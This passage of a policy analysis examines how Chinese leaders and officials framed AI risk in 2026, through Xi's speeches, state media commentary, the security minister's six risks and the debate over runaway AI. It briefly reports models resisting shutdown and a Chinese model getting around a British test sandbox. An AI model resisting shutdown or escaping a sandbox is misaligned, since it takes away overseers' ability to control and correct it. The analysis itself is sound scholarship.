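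Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes the July speech as a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The phrase "increasingly apparent" partly supports this, since it describes something already under way. But a double-edged sword is useful as well as dangerous, and Xi applied the image to frontier technologies generally. He had also told the Politburo in April 2025, in the present tense, that AI "brings" unprecedented risks. The clearer change is from the "potential risks" of 2018 to the wording of 2025, and the July speech continues it with a more vivid phrase.

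Earlier in the speech, Xi put AI first among the frontier fields in which the state should organise major projects, and he wanted scientists to use it in their research. Most of his practical instructions were about increasing China's technological strength and spending research money better.

Xinhua's summary of the speech, released the same day, left out Xi's remark that AI is a double-edged sword. The English version, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), mentions AI only as a field for major projects. Its passage on risk covers "sci-tech ethics and security" in general.

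### Four questions and four observations: the speech of 17 July 2026

Nine days later, Xi gave the opening address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was the first time he had attended in person, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid 2026). His most substantive earlier speeches on AI had been at Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of them, according to Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany. She makes this point in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, in which several specialists discuss the Shanghai speech for DigiChina.

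This time Xinhua published the entire speech in Chinese and English. The audience included foreign officials, and Xi celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body based in Shanghai. The speech is therefore a diplomatic text, and its closest earlier parallel is the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

Near the beginning of *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked the international community four questions: how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think, how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the AI gap between rich and poor countries keeps widening. The first question is the most striking, because it treats AI as something people will have to live alongside.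 Xi did not say that thinking machines would be hostile or would escape their owners' control.

He then made four observations on what countries should do. In the first, on growth, he encouraged countries to share open-source technology and use AI throughout their economies. The second was about risk. In the third, on culture, he said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. In the fourth, on international governance, he called for an important role for the United Nations and help for developing countries.

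Xi calls AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asks governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously. Chinese officials use "inherent" for dangers that arise within AI systems, such as a model behaving unpredictably, and "secondary" for dangers that come from how people use them. Arcesati thinks the distinction may show that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models, but Xi gives no example of either kind of risk. He recommends that other countries adopt the laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that he has wanted for China since April 2025. He also says governments should prevent abuse and malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

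The Chinese wording of this last demand is the same as in the 2023 Initiative. It matters that Xi repeated it in person, but the position is not new. Near the end of the speech, he uses newer language, asking for timely improvements to measures against "loss of control" (失控). Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, because in January he had spoken of technology in general. Readers disagree about what he meant by the term.

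The Chinese sentence makes a comparison that the official English leaves out. Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more correctly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. He presents AI's speed as a reason for urgency. He also assumes that some measures already exist, since he asks for them to be improved.

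The Yunnan provincial foreign affairs office published the two versions side by side, and they differ in several other places that bear on risk.

| Chinese | Official English | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 治理如何跟上？ | "through adaptive governance" | How can governance keep up? |
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | Gives equal weight to development and security |
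| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | Safe (or secure), reliable and controllable |
| 措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures" | The more promptly measures must improve |

The most important difference between the Chinese and English texts concerns development and security. Xi is describing China's own approach, and in Chinese he uses a version of the party's standing formula. The English translators turned this into a special emphasis on safety, so someone who read only the English could easily conclude that Xi had put caution first. He then compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Ambassador Zhang Jun had used the image of a runaway wild horse as a warning in 2023, but Xi uses his to describe something valuable that he wants to keep running.

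In the passage on culture, Xi wants countries to "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". The surrounding sentences are about respect between civilisations, so he was more likely thinking of whose culture and political outlook AI systems would spread than of AI alignment. Alignment researchers reading in English could also misread the phrase as support for their field.

### Xi's objection to overstretching national security

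After asking for human control, Xi says that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and oppose any country putting its own security above that of others. He names no country, but the complaint resembles the one about American trade restrictions in the 2023 Initiative. By July 2026 the dispute between China and the United States covered AI models as well as chips. DigiChina's introduction to the forum describes "tit-for-tat" cybersecurity measures by the two countries aimed at the most advanced models.

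Xi uses *anquan* in one paragraph both for protection against AI and for the national security that other governments cite when they restrict trade with China. Counting his mentions of security would therefore mix his worries about the technology with his objection to American policy. Protection against AI requires more regulation, but when Xi objects to overstretching national security, he is asking governments to withdraw restrictions.

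His own government might find the principle hard to follow. The party has treated AI as a national security matter since at least 2023, and Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open-source models. She finds it unclear whether officials would do this out of fear of the models' behaviour or to keep Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

### How much the July speeches changed

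In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the two July speeches. Lu argues that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or in a brief list with other subjects. In Shanghai, Xi discussed it second out of four subjects. Lu also points to his request for an early warning system.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Xi had already asked for early warning in April 2025, and on 8 July he still left risk until his final point, as in the older pattern. Risk came earlier on 17 July, but that may be partly because the audience was foreign, since the 2023 Initiative also gave risk far more room than the party's domestic texts did. The change in vocabulary is better evidence. Within six months Xi spoke of technology out of control, of harmful effects that were increasingly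 apparent, and of AI in particular escaping control. None of this language appears in the 2018 readout, the 2023 Initiative or the April 2025 readout.

Xinhua again left much of what Xi said about risk out of its short report, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The report includes his remarks on human control and his objection to overstretching national security, but omits the inherent and secondary risks, the monitoring systems and loss of control. Xinhua probably cut these only for length, as the full speech was available the same day.

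Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects regulators to bring in more testing of what models can do before release, and stricter rules on what companies may release at all. These measures would give "technical monitoring" a practical meaning, but Xi mentioned neither. He also repeated China's support for open-source AI, which developers cannot easily recall once others have downloaded it.

Conference participants were considering other forms of oversight. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, attended smaller sessions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Sacks reports that participants asked whether agents should have legal status and liability, and whether every humanoid robot should carry an identity number for real-time safety monitoring. These questions were still open, and Xi had not endorsed any of the answers.

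### The Washington summit and Wuzhen

Xi also raised human control of AI when he met President Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, though the public record of what he said is thin. The Business Times' *China media says US shares responsibility for managing AI* relies on a 27 September post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster. According to the post, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control and benefits the public. The post also says that managing AI well means dealing with misuse and loss of control, but this appears to be the account's own commentary, so it doesn't show that Xi mentioned loss of control to Trump.

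The account also saw shared dangers beyond accidents with advanced AI. In a separate commentary, it suggested that China and the United States could jointly address risks from what it called Japan's "digital militarism". As an example, it accused the Japanese government of using an AI platform from Japan's Digital Agency to promote a distorted view of the Second World War. The commentary presents this as an AI risk, though the dispute is about history and propaganda.

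Premier Li Qiang, who heads the State Council, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. According to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, he urged countries to keep humans in control of intelligent machines and make sure algorithms respect shared ethical values. Much of the speech follows Xi's in July, including the support for open source and the offer of help to developing countries. Li also opposed a "digital iron curtain", a sharper version of the complaint about national security.

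Li said that technology should increase people's abilities and well-being, and he warned more concretely than Xi had in Shanghai against people becoming "mere appendages of technology". A machine could cause this while working exactly as its makers intended, if the people around it lost their skills, their independence or their say over their own work. Li also warned that technology could deepen social divisions. The newspaper's account includes warnings that AI can now find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks within hours, but these came from the security company Qi An Xin and other experts at the event, not from Li.

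## AI risk in party journals and official magazines

After Xi gives an important speech, state journalists, officials and academics spend months explaining it to the rest of the party and the public. They quote him, add examples and apply his words to their own fields. Some are much more specific about the dangers of AI than he is. In September 2026, for instance, the minister of state security named two American AI models as signs of a new stage in cyberattacks. But these writers differ in how closely they speak for the leadership.

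Xinhua and People's Daily publish reactions and commentary within days of Xinhua releasing a readout or a full speech. *Qiushi* may print the speech later, and officials and academics quote it in essays while it remains current. When DigiChina gathered specialists to discuss the April 2025 study session on AI a week after it took place, they still had only Xinhua's report.

### The fine horse

In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI should be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. His word for "fine horse", 千里马, means one that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day.

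Official media began preparing readers before he spoke. On 15 July, Banyuetan, a magazine that Xinhua runs for the party's Propaganda Department, published a Xinhua "study note" on how Xi had guided the development and governance of AI.

The day after the speech, Xinhua reported how people at the conference had received it. Xinhua called the horse a vivid comparison that contains "profound dialectical thinking" and shows how to coordinate the development of AI with its governance. It also quoted Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, on the two halves of the phrase. Zhou wants China to release the momentum for "running fast" and to build a firm safety baseline for "running steadily".

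On 19 July, four Xinhua reporters published a commentary on the part of the speech about risk. They repeat Zhou's explanation almost word for word, without using quotation marks or naming him. They may have taken it from their colleagues' report, or they and Zhou may have worked from the same guidance. Either way, the two texts are not independent evidence of how people understood Xi.

The commentary changes the earlier report's reference to coordinating development and *governance* to development and *security* (发展和安全), so the horse comparison now illustrates the party's standing formula. This is a fair reading, since Xi had used a version of the formula just before the comparison.

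The reporters then take the image further than Xi did. In discussing his demand that AI always remain under human control, they write that he has shown how to ride the horse well, which suggests that control means guiding an animal that keeps running. Later they make the image, which was about how to manage AI, part of a complaint about trade restrictions. They write that running steadily should mean steadiness for the whole world and not for one country alone, then turn to Xi's objection to overstretching national security and add that technological barriers only widen gaps and increase risk.

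The commentary also gives some examples of the "inherent and secondary risks" that Xi had asked governments to take seriously but had not named. The reporters mention technological ethics, data security and systems of regulation. The list is loose, since weak regulation is not a danger inside an AI model. Xi had also asked how humans should get along with machines that begin to think. The reporters write of machines that begin to "think autonomously", but the harms they describe are familiar: biased algorithms may widen the digital divide, people may see only information that suits them, and companies may misuse personal data.

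In a more dramatic sentence, the reporters say China is working to stop AI from getting out of control and turning on human well-being. The verb they use, 反噬, suggests a creature that bites its keeper. But in the same passage they assure readers that making AI safe does not mean putting development in shackles.

Xinhua's commentaries on a speech by Xi are good evidence of how the party wants people to understand the speech. They are weaker evidence of what he had in mind, and they do not make policy. Other websites also repost them widely. People's Daily Online reposted this one on 21 July, as did a Hunan website that collects reports about Xi, so a search for the horse would turn up many copies of the same article.

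### What the reactions leave out

The report of 18 July quotes presidents, prime ministers, company founders, United Nations officials and Chinese academics, and none of them disagrees with Xi or questions him. Some hardly respond to what he said. The reporters quote Xi's sentence about improving measures against loss of control, then quote Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, saying he strongly agrees. Wang then talks about AI benefiting the whole world and does not mention control.

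Xinhua quotes Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, as saying that AI's "double-edged sword" effect is increasingly apparent. It doesn't mention that Xi had used the same words in his speech to scientists ten days earlier, so a reader who missed the speech might take the remark as an expert's own assessment.

Xi's request that countries shape the values of AI with humanity's common values is ambiguous. Another participant, Zeng Yi, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, treats it as a remark about exchange between civilisations, and speaks of using *plural* values to shape those that AI follows. This supports the view that Xi was talking mainly about culture.

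### Which sentence officials quote

Two essays in People's Daily show that the same wording can stay in use for years. Both appeared in the newspaper's column for long essays on theory, which is separate from its editorials. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, published on 16 June 2026, argues that AI is redrawing the boundaries of national security. It opens with Xi's request at the October 2018 study session for stronger analysis and prevention of "potential risks".

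By 1 December the column was quoting a newer text, Xi's Shanghai speech. That day's People's Daily essay, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, opens with the heading of the speech's passage on risk, "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability". Two essays are too few to prove that official writers in general began quoting a different text after July, but they do show that the appearance of a phrase about "potential risks" in 2026 does not indicate when the leadership adopted it.

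### *Qiushi* and its website

A speech gains standing when *Qiushi* prints it, because publication in the Central Committee's journal signals that officials should study it. The journal has printed two speeches by Xi that bear on the risks of AI, although neither is mainly about AI.

Xi gave the earlier speech on 25 January 2019 to a Politburo study session on the media, and *Qiushi* published it on 16 March. He wanted news organisations to explore using AI to gather, produce and distribute news. He also wanted algorithms to be guided by "mainstream values", the party's term for values it approves of, and asked officials to guard against risks from big data and other new technologies. He was concerned with who decides what people read, and an algorithm could cause trouble just by giving readers what they liked.

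Xi gave the later speech on 28 May 2021 to the Chinese academies of sciences and engineering and the national association for science and technology. *Qiushi* printed it on 1 May 2022. Xi said that science and technology are a powerful tool for development but "may also become a source of risk". He asked for early study of the social risks, ethical problems and conflicts between rules that they might bring, and for better laws, ethics reviews and regulation. When he spoke to the same bodies in July 2026, he used the image of a double-edged sword to make much the same point, this time naming AI.

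The delay matters more for a speech given behind closed doors than for one Xinhua had already published, such as the 2021 speech. The printed text of a closed-door speech can include what a summary left out, as the full version of Xi's January 2026 speech on future industries did.

*Qiushi* also publishes articles by ministers, provincial leaders and academics. Publication shows that the editors found an argument acceptable and worth officials' time, but the views are the author's own.

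The journal's website also reposts news from other outlets, including the Xinhua report of 18 July with the horse and Zhou Bowen's explanation. The page appeared on 19 July and lists Xinhua as the source and its reporters as the authors. Citing it as a *Qiushi* article would give a news report the authority of the Central Committee's theoretical journal. Articles from the journal itself carry an issue number on the site.

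### The study guide to the Third Plenum

The party issues study guides to its major decisions so that officials know how to interpret them. The guide to the July 2024 plenum's decision says much more about AI safety than the decision itself, which has a single clause on it. The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024) quotes the guide's call for China to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". According to the magazine, the guide also says that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind", that it must always be controllable, and that regulators should act before harm occurs.

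The wording is unusually direct for a party text. The standing formula leaves open how to balance development and security, but the guide describes a conflict between them and says that security should take priority over growth. However, it rejects only growth that sacrifices safety, and officials could argue that most of China's AI industry does not do this.

The Economist reports that Xi is said to have edited the guide himself. Even if he did, he may not have written the sentences on AI or paid them special attention. The guide explains the plenum's decision but does not replace it.

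### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin is minister and party secretary of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026, the magazine *China Cyberspace* posted an article by him on its WeChat account. The article's title, as reported in Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, calls for a comprehensive security barrier for AI and for AI's healthy and orderly development. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) reports that the article also appeared in the magazine's eighth issue of the year.

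Chen begins by quoting what Xi said at the April 2025 study session. In the quotation, reproduced in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), Xi calls on China to advance AI research, industry and applications, improve the system for supervising AI, and "firmly grasp the initiative" in both development and governance. Chen then tells readers to see the opportunities and take the lead, but also to recognise the risks and guard against them. He lists six risks. JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, reposted the whole passage the next day.

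**Political security.** Chen writes that by June 2026, AI products had more than 500 million users in China, and AI models there were processing over 140 trillion tokens (small units of text, often a word or part of one) a day. He says "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives can use generative AI to make fake video, audio, text and pictures, and to run automated accounts that pose as ordinary users. This lets them produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, spread harmful information and stir up hostility between groups. Chen calls this public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare against China, and says it directly threatens the country's political system and ideology.

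The danger comes from people misusing AI that works as intended. Chen explains the mechanism but does not describe a particular campaign or say how much such material has reached Chinese users.

**Cyber attack and defence.** Chen says Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, recent models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, mark a new stage. Attackers have normally needed skill and time to find a flaw in a computer system, write software that exploits it and, often, link several flaws together to reach a valuable target. According to Chen, AI now speeds up the search for flaws and the writing of malicious software. He says some states and organisations can quickly find many flaws, automatically link them into a route of attack and complete complex hacking tasks.

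He calls the result an industrialisation of software flaws, in which attack and defence are automated and AI is pitted against AI. It lowers the skill and money an attacker needs. He sees serious danger for China's critical information infrastructure, a legal category that includes networks in energy, transport and finance. He cites the two models as evidence of what AI can now do, but doesn't accuse either company of attacking China.

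**Espionage and leaks.** Chen describes two ways China loses information. First, foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect web pages automatically, search large bodies of data and build profiles of people, in search of state data, trade secrets and personal information. Second, some Chinese users send sensitive material abroad by processing it with foreign AI products. Chen blames users' poor awareness of security for large-scale leaks.

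Chen's example is a group of open-source AI agent tools known as "lobsters", which became very popular in China in the first half of 2026. To act for a user, an agent needs access to their files and programs. Chen warns that outsiders can take over a tool's permissions remotely and that the tool can leak sensitive data. He calls these problems structural, which suggests that he sees them as part of how the tools work rather than as isolated faults. He does not describe an agent acting on aims of its own.

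**Technological monopoly.** Chen writes that certain countries lead in AI theory, model design and computing power, and use that lead to hold others back. He says they blacklist foreign companies, impose controls on technology, monopolize industry standards and keep their systems closed so that outsiders cannot see the code, and that they justify all this as protecting national security. He argues that these practices divide the world's AI supply chain and make development more unequal. Zaobao reads the passage as criticism of the United States, which Chen does not name.

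Listing a foreign government's restrictions as an AI risk makes sense if "risk" covers anything about AI that could weaken China, rather than only harm caused by AI systems. Bloomberg connects the passage with Xi's objection in July to overstretching national security. Chen goes further by treating the restrictions as one of the dangers that China needs a system to prevent.

**Social governance.** Chen says AI brings uncertainty to public order for several reasons. People cannot see how some algorithms reach their results, and someone may deliberately corrupt a model's training data. Both problems can strengthen existing social prejudices. Misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust. It may also be hard to establish who is responsible for the consequences of an automated decision.

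He attributes these problems to AI developing faster than laws, ethical principles and government institutions, but gives no incident as an example. This part of his list is the closest to what regulators elsewhere worry about. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) says that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. That is a fair account of his emphasis, though opaque decisions and unclear liability would trouble China even if it had no rivals.

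**Warfare.** Chen writes that whoever can use algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will control the battlefield. He cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where he says AI combined intelligence from different sources, helped commanders make decisions, identified targets, supported combat and influenced perceptions. He says AI was moving from a supporting role in war to a key one.

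In this passage, he worries about an opponent whose AI works well. He does not mention that a military system might choose the wrong target or escalate a conflict. The same facts could therefore support building more military AI as easily as limiting it.

### Chen's remedies

UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* reports that Chen first insists on the party's overall leadership and on its control of the internet and data, and wants to turn that leadership into effective governance of AI. His second remedy is for government departments to work together across fields and make AI part of other security work, with laws, strategies, policies and risk controls that fit together.

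Chen also wants an AI security supervision platform, which would give some institutional form to the monitoring and early warning that Xi has asked for since April 2025. He expects officials to study how AI is developing, judge which new technologies may become dangerous and close gaps promptly. Zaobao reports that they would also publish regular guides for companies and government departments on avoiding risks. These guides could help with the leaks Chen describes, if users followed them, but would do little to stop a foreign state with an advanced hacking model.

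Part of Chen's answer to risk is to develop Chinese technology. He proposes more research into the basic principles of AI and into chips, development software and applications. He also wants national and local pools of data, and faster work on the network that sends computing tasks from China's crowded east to data centres in the west. Domestic chips would make China less vulnerable to export controls, and good Chinese products would give users less reason to send data abroad.

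The remaining proposals concern law, public education and diplomacy. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants stronger security reviews and faster progress on laws specific to AI research, development, use and oversight. He also opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and calls for a fair and open system of international rules.

China Daily's English account reports the threat to China's political and ideological security, but leaves out the remedy that Chen puts first in the Chinese version, the party's leadership. It also omits both American models, the "lobster" tools and the war with Iran. As a result, the minister comes across as more technocratic to the state newspaper's foreign readers than to Chinese readers. China Daily may have made these cuts to keep the article short, or out of caution toward the United States shortly before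 Xi's visit to Washington.

### How far Chen speaks for the leadership

Chen's article is strong evidence of how the Ministry of State Security sees AI. As the ministry's head, he can draw on intelligence that other authors lack, and he would be unlikely to publish on so sensitive a subject without approval. But he was not appointed to the Politburo in October 2022. The article also reflects his job, since a minister responsible for catching spies could be expected to see risks of espionage and hostile propaganda in AI.

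Chen had already made similar arguments about security in general. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* reviews the ten years since Xi introduced that concept in 2014. It praises the legal system built around the concept and calls for more technological self-reliance and better ways to counter foreign sanctions. Several of Chen's remedies for AI risks apply an existing programme to a new technology.

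*China Cyberspace* belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, which has its own responsibilities for regulating AI. Publication in the magazine does not make the minister's list the regulator's own. On 1 September, less than two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the Administration's cybersecurity coordination bureau, had presented five AI risks at a press conference. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) includes agents, ethics and loss of control among its keywords. Loss of control is not one of Chen's six headings, so the two agencies may divide the subject differently.

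Some foreign coverage tied Chen's article to a debate in the United States. The day before it appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a blog post that AI's capabilities were outpacing its safeguards. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, set Chen's warning beside what he described as Beijing's dismissal of calls for a slowdown. But Bloomberg notes that Chen doesn't mention those calls and finds no sign that anyone coordinated the timing. A minister's article for a printed magazine would normally take far longer than a day to prepare, so his silence is very little evidence of his view on a slowdown, and any claim that Beijing rejects one has to rest on other Chinese statements.

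### Fu Xiaoqiang in *Study Times*

On 26 November 2026, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, printed a front-page article by Fu Xiaoqiang about the growing difficulty of recognising threats to national security. Fu is president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) describes as linked to the Chinese intelligence services.

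Fu's central argument is that AI, quantum computing and gene editing are advancing exponentially while laws, ethical norms and supervision adapt slowly, so dangers build up in areas that nobody yet regulates. Chen makes the same point in his passage on social governance, and Xi had asked in July how governance could keep up. Fu uses this lag as a general explanation of why security agencies may notice a threat too late.

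He also thinks the threats have become harder to see. They used to be mostly physical but now involve algorithms, data and narratives. Fake videos, manipulation of people's thinking and biased algorithms can weaken social trust, change the public's mood and interfere with the state's decisions. Because economic, financial and information systems depend on one another, a cyber attack, a false news story or a break in a supply chain can have consequences out of proportion to the event itself.

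Fu's main proposal is a national network that would use AI to detect risks. It would combine information from different state bodies and industries to watch for technological, cyber, financial and biological threats in real time. Much of this work would involve monitoring society, which is different from testing whether an AI model is dangerous. Fu concedes that AI can also create risks, amplify them and make them harder to detect. His network would be open to the same problem, since biased algorithms or false data could cause it to raise false alarms or miss real threats.

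He also wants to strengthen the party's centralised leadership of national security and speed up legislation on AI, data security and biotechnology. He says China should depend less on foreign technology and hold reserves of strategic materials, and that officials should prepare for worst-case scenarios. Like Chen, he accuses unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals.

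Fu's article ran on the front page of the Party School's newspaper, which gives him a large audience among officials and shows that the editors considered his argument important. But he ranks below Chen and writes as the head of a research institute. Their agreement is also less significant because both men work in or close to the same intelligence system. For now, the article is a proposal from an influential adviser, though it will look like an early account of official policy if his detection network later appears in a plan or regulation.

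## Which danger the leaders mean

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin listed six AI risks, putting threats to party rule first and giving loss of control no separate heading. The next day a committee working under the internet regulator published a classification of AI risks that describes models resisting shutdown. Both texts are official, but they support different accounts of what worries China's leaders.

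One interpretation is that China's leaders have come to fear that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Another is that they worry mainly about the party's hold on power and about what hostile foreigners could do with the technology. The difference affects what China might agree to. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to tell its rivals when a test goes wrong, but one that fears subversion has a reason to keep quiet.

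### The case that they fear runaway AI

MIRI states the first view most directly. Its July 2026 brief says Xi warned in Shanghai that AI "could escape human control", and places his speech beside remarks by other leaders. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. The Economist had already asked in 2024 whether Xi was an "AI doomer", quoting the party's study guide to the Third Plenum.

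MIRI collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection favors statements that support that view. Xi asked for measures against loss of control, which MIRI paraphrased as a warning that AI could escape. Ding used "rhino" to describe a danger that comes from rivalry between states, and he did not say in the quoted passage what AI itself might do.

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue that a small group of scientists and former officials, who seem genuinely afraid of a catastrophe, has gained a recognised place close to the government. The study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents.

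They also suggest a self-interested reason for the leaders to listen. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it became plausible that a dangerous system would appear first in a Chinese laboratory. Chinese leaders might find that more troubling than a foreign product that most of their citizens can't access. In DigiChina's forum on the July 2026 speech, Xiaomeng Lu writes that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate how people used them.

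At least one incident has since involved a Chinese model. In August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Some Chinese executives still regard the danger as mostly American. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Eric Xu, one of the executives who take turns as chairman of Huawei, questioned whether Chinese models were capable enough yet to pose the kind of danger that worried American companies. He thought Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel it.

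### China's AI safety institute

The group that Singer and colleagues describe launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in late 2023. MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, but that is when the Carnegie study came out.

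The British and American institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack. CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, showed few signs of taking on such work. Its main function is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found that it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees.

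Some of its members do test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have checked them for output that the government considers harmful and for abilities such as advising users on dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear, according to the study.

A document that CnAISDA shared in Paris goes further than Xi has in public. It calls for scientific agreement on "red lines" and for early warning of AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The English version calls for early warning *thresholds*, which would require someone to decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.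 Singer and colleagues suggest that its founders wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

They conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, which it could want to do without fearing AI. Their evidence that the group has influenced the leadership is Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo. The speech, given two months after the group's launch, mentioned "unprecedented" risks and monitoring and early-warning systems. They say only that the group "may" be having an effect. The timing fits, but DeepSeek's success came in the same few months and could also explain why the leaders were paying more attention.

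### What the scientists have told them

The best evidence of influence is the demand that AI always remain under human control, which Xi adopted after it appeared in an expert committee's 2021 ethical norms. The committee's chair was Xue Lan, who also advises the State Council. In 2024 Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", so at least one person behind the demand has the extreme danger in mind. But the demand passed through a ministry, the diplomatic service and Xi's speechwriters before he used it, and none of them needed to share Xue's reasons for wanting it.

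Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, was blunter at the World AI Conference in 2024. He said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi had publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter that year. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but not that he agrees with him about extinction.

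At least one of CnAISDA's member institutions, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has had direct access to the Politburo. Yu Xiaohui of the academy lectured at the January 2026 session where Xi spoke of technology getting out of control. Yu may have raised the subject, but no public record shows what he said about it.

The scientists also disagree with one another, so a leader who took advice from several of them could come away with different fears. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares three of them. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety to improve as fast as capability.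 Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has worried more about biased algorithms and fraud with fake video, which are already causing harm.

Logogram argues that such statements are not a show for foreigners, since many of the scientists' warnings were in Chinese, at events with only Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. But the newsletter also notes that experts avoid contradicting the party and can speak most freely where the leaders have not settled on a view. Their warnings are therefore better evidence that the subject is open for discussion than that the leaders share their fears.

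### The case that they fear for party rule

The second view is based on Chen's article. According to *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, Beijing's greatest concern is that "hostile forces" will use AI for propaganda and psychological warfare. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French translation of Chen's article with commentary, argues that the party worries above all about losing control of the political process. The commentary describes China's race to develop AI as inseparable from the need to preserve party control.

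China's AI regulations support this view. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots dealt largely with what people might read or see. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control, but still describes the party's focus on "information content" as unwavering.

Le Grand Continent also claims that China's leaders and technology executives, unlike their American and European counterparts, have said little about AI development racing ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the government's statements the week before. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that on 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to American executives' calls for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering". A day later he said that the speed of AI made it more important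 to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The government rejected the proposed slowdown, but Guo's warning about control closely followed Xi's July speech.

The Bloomberg report and the French commentary also both rely heavily on Chen. His list reflects his job and would probably be much the same whatever the rest of the leadership thought.

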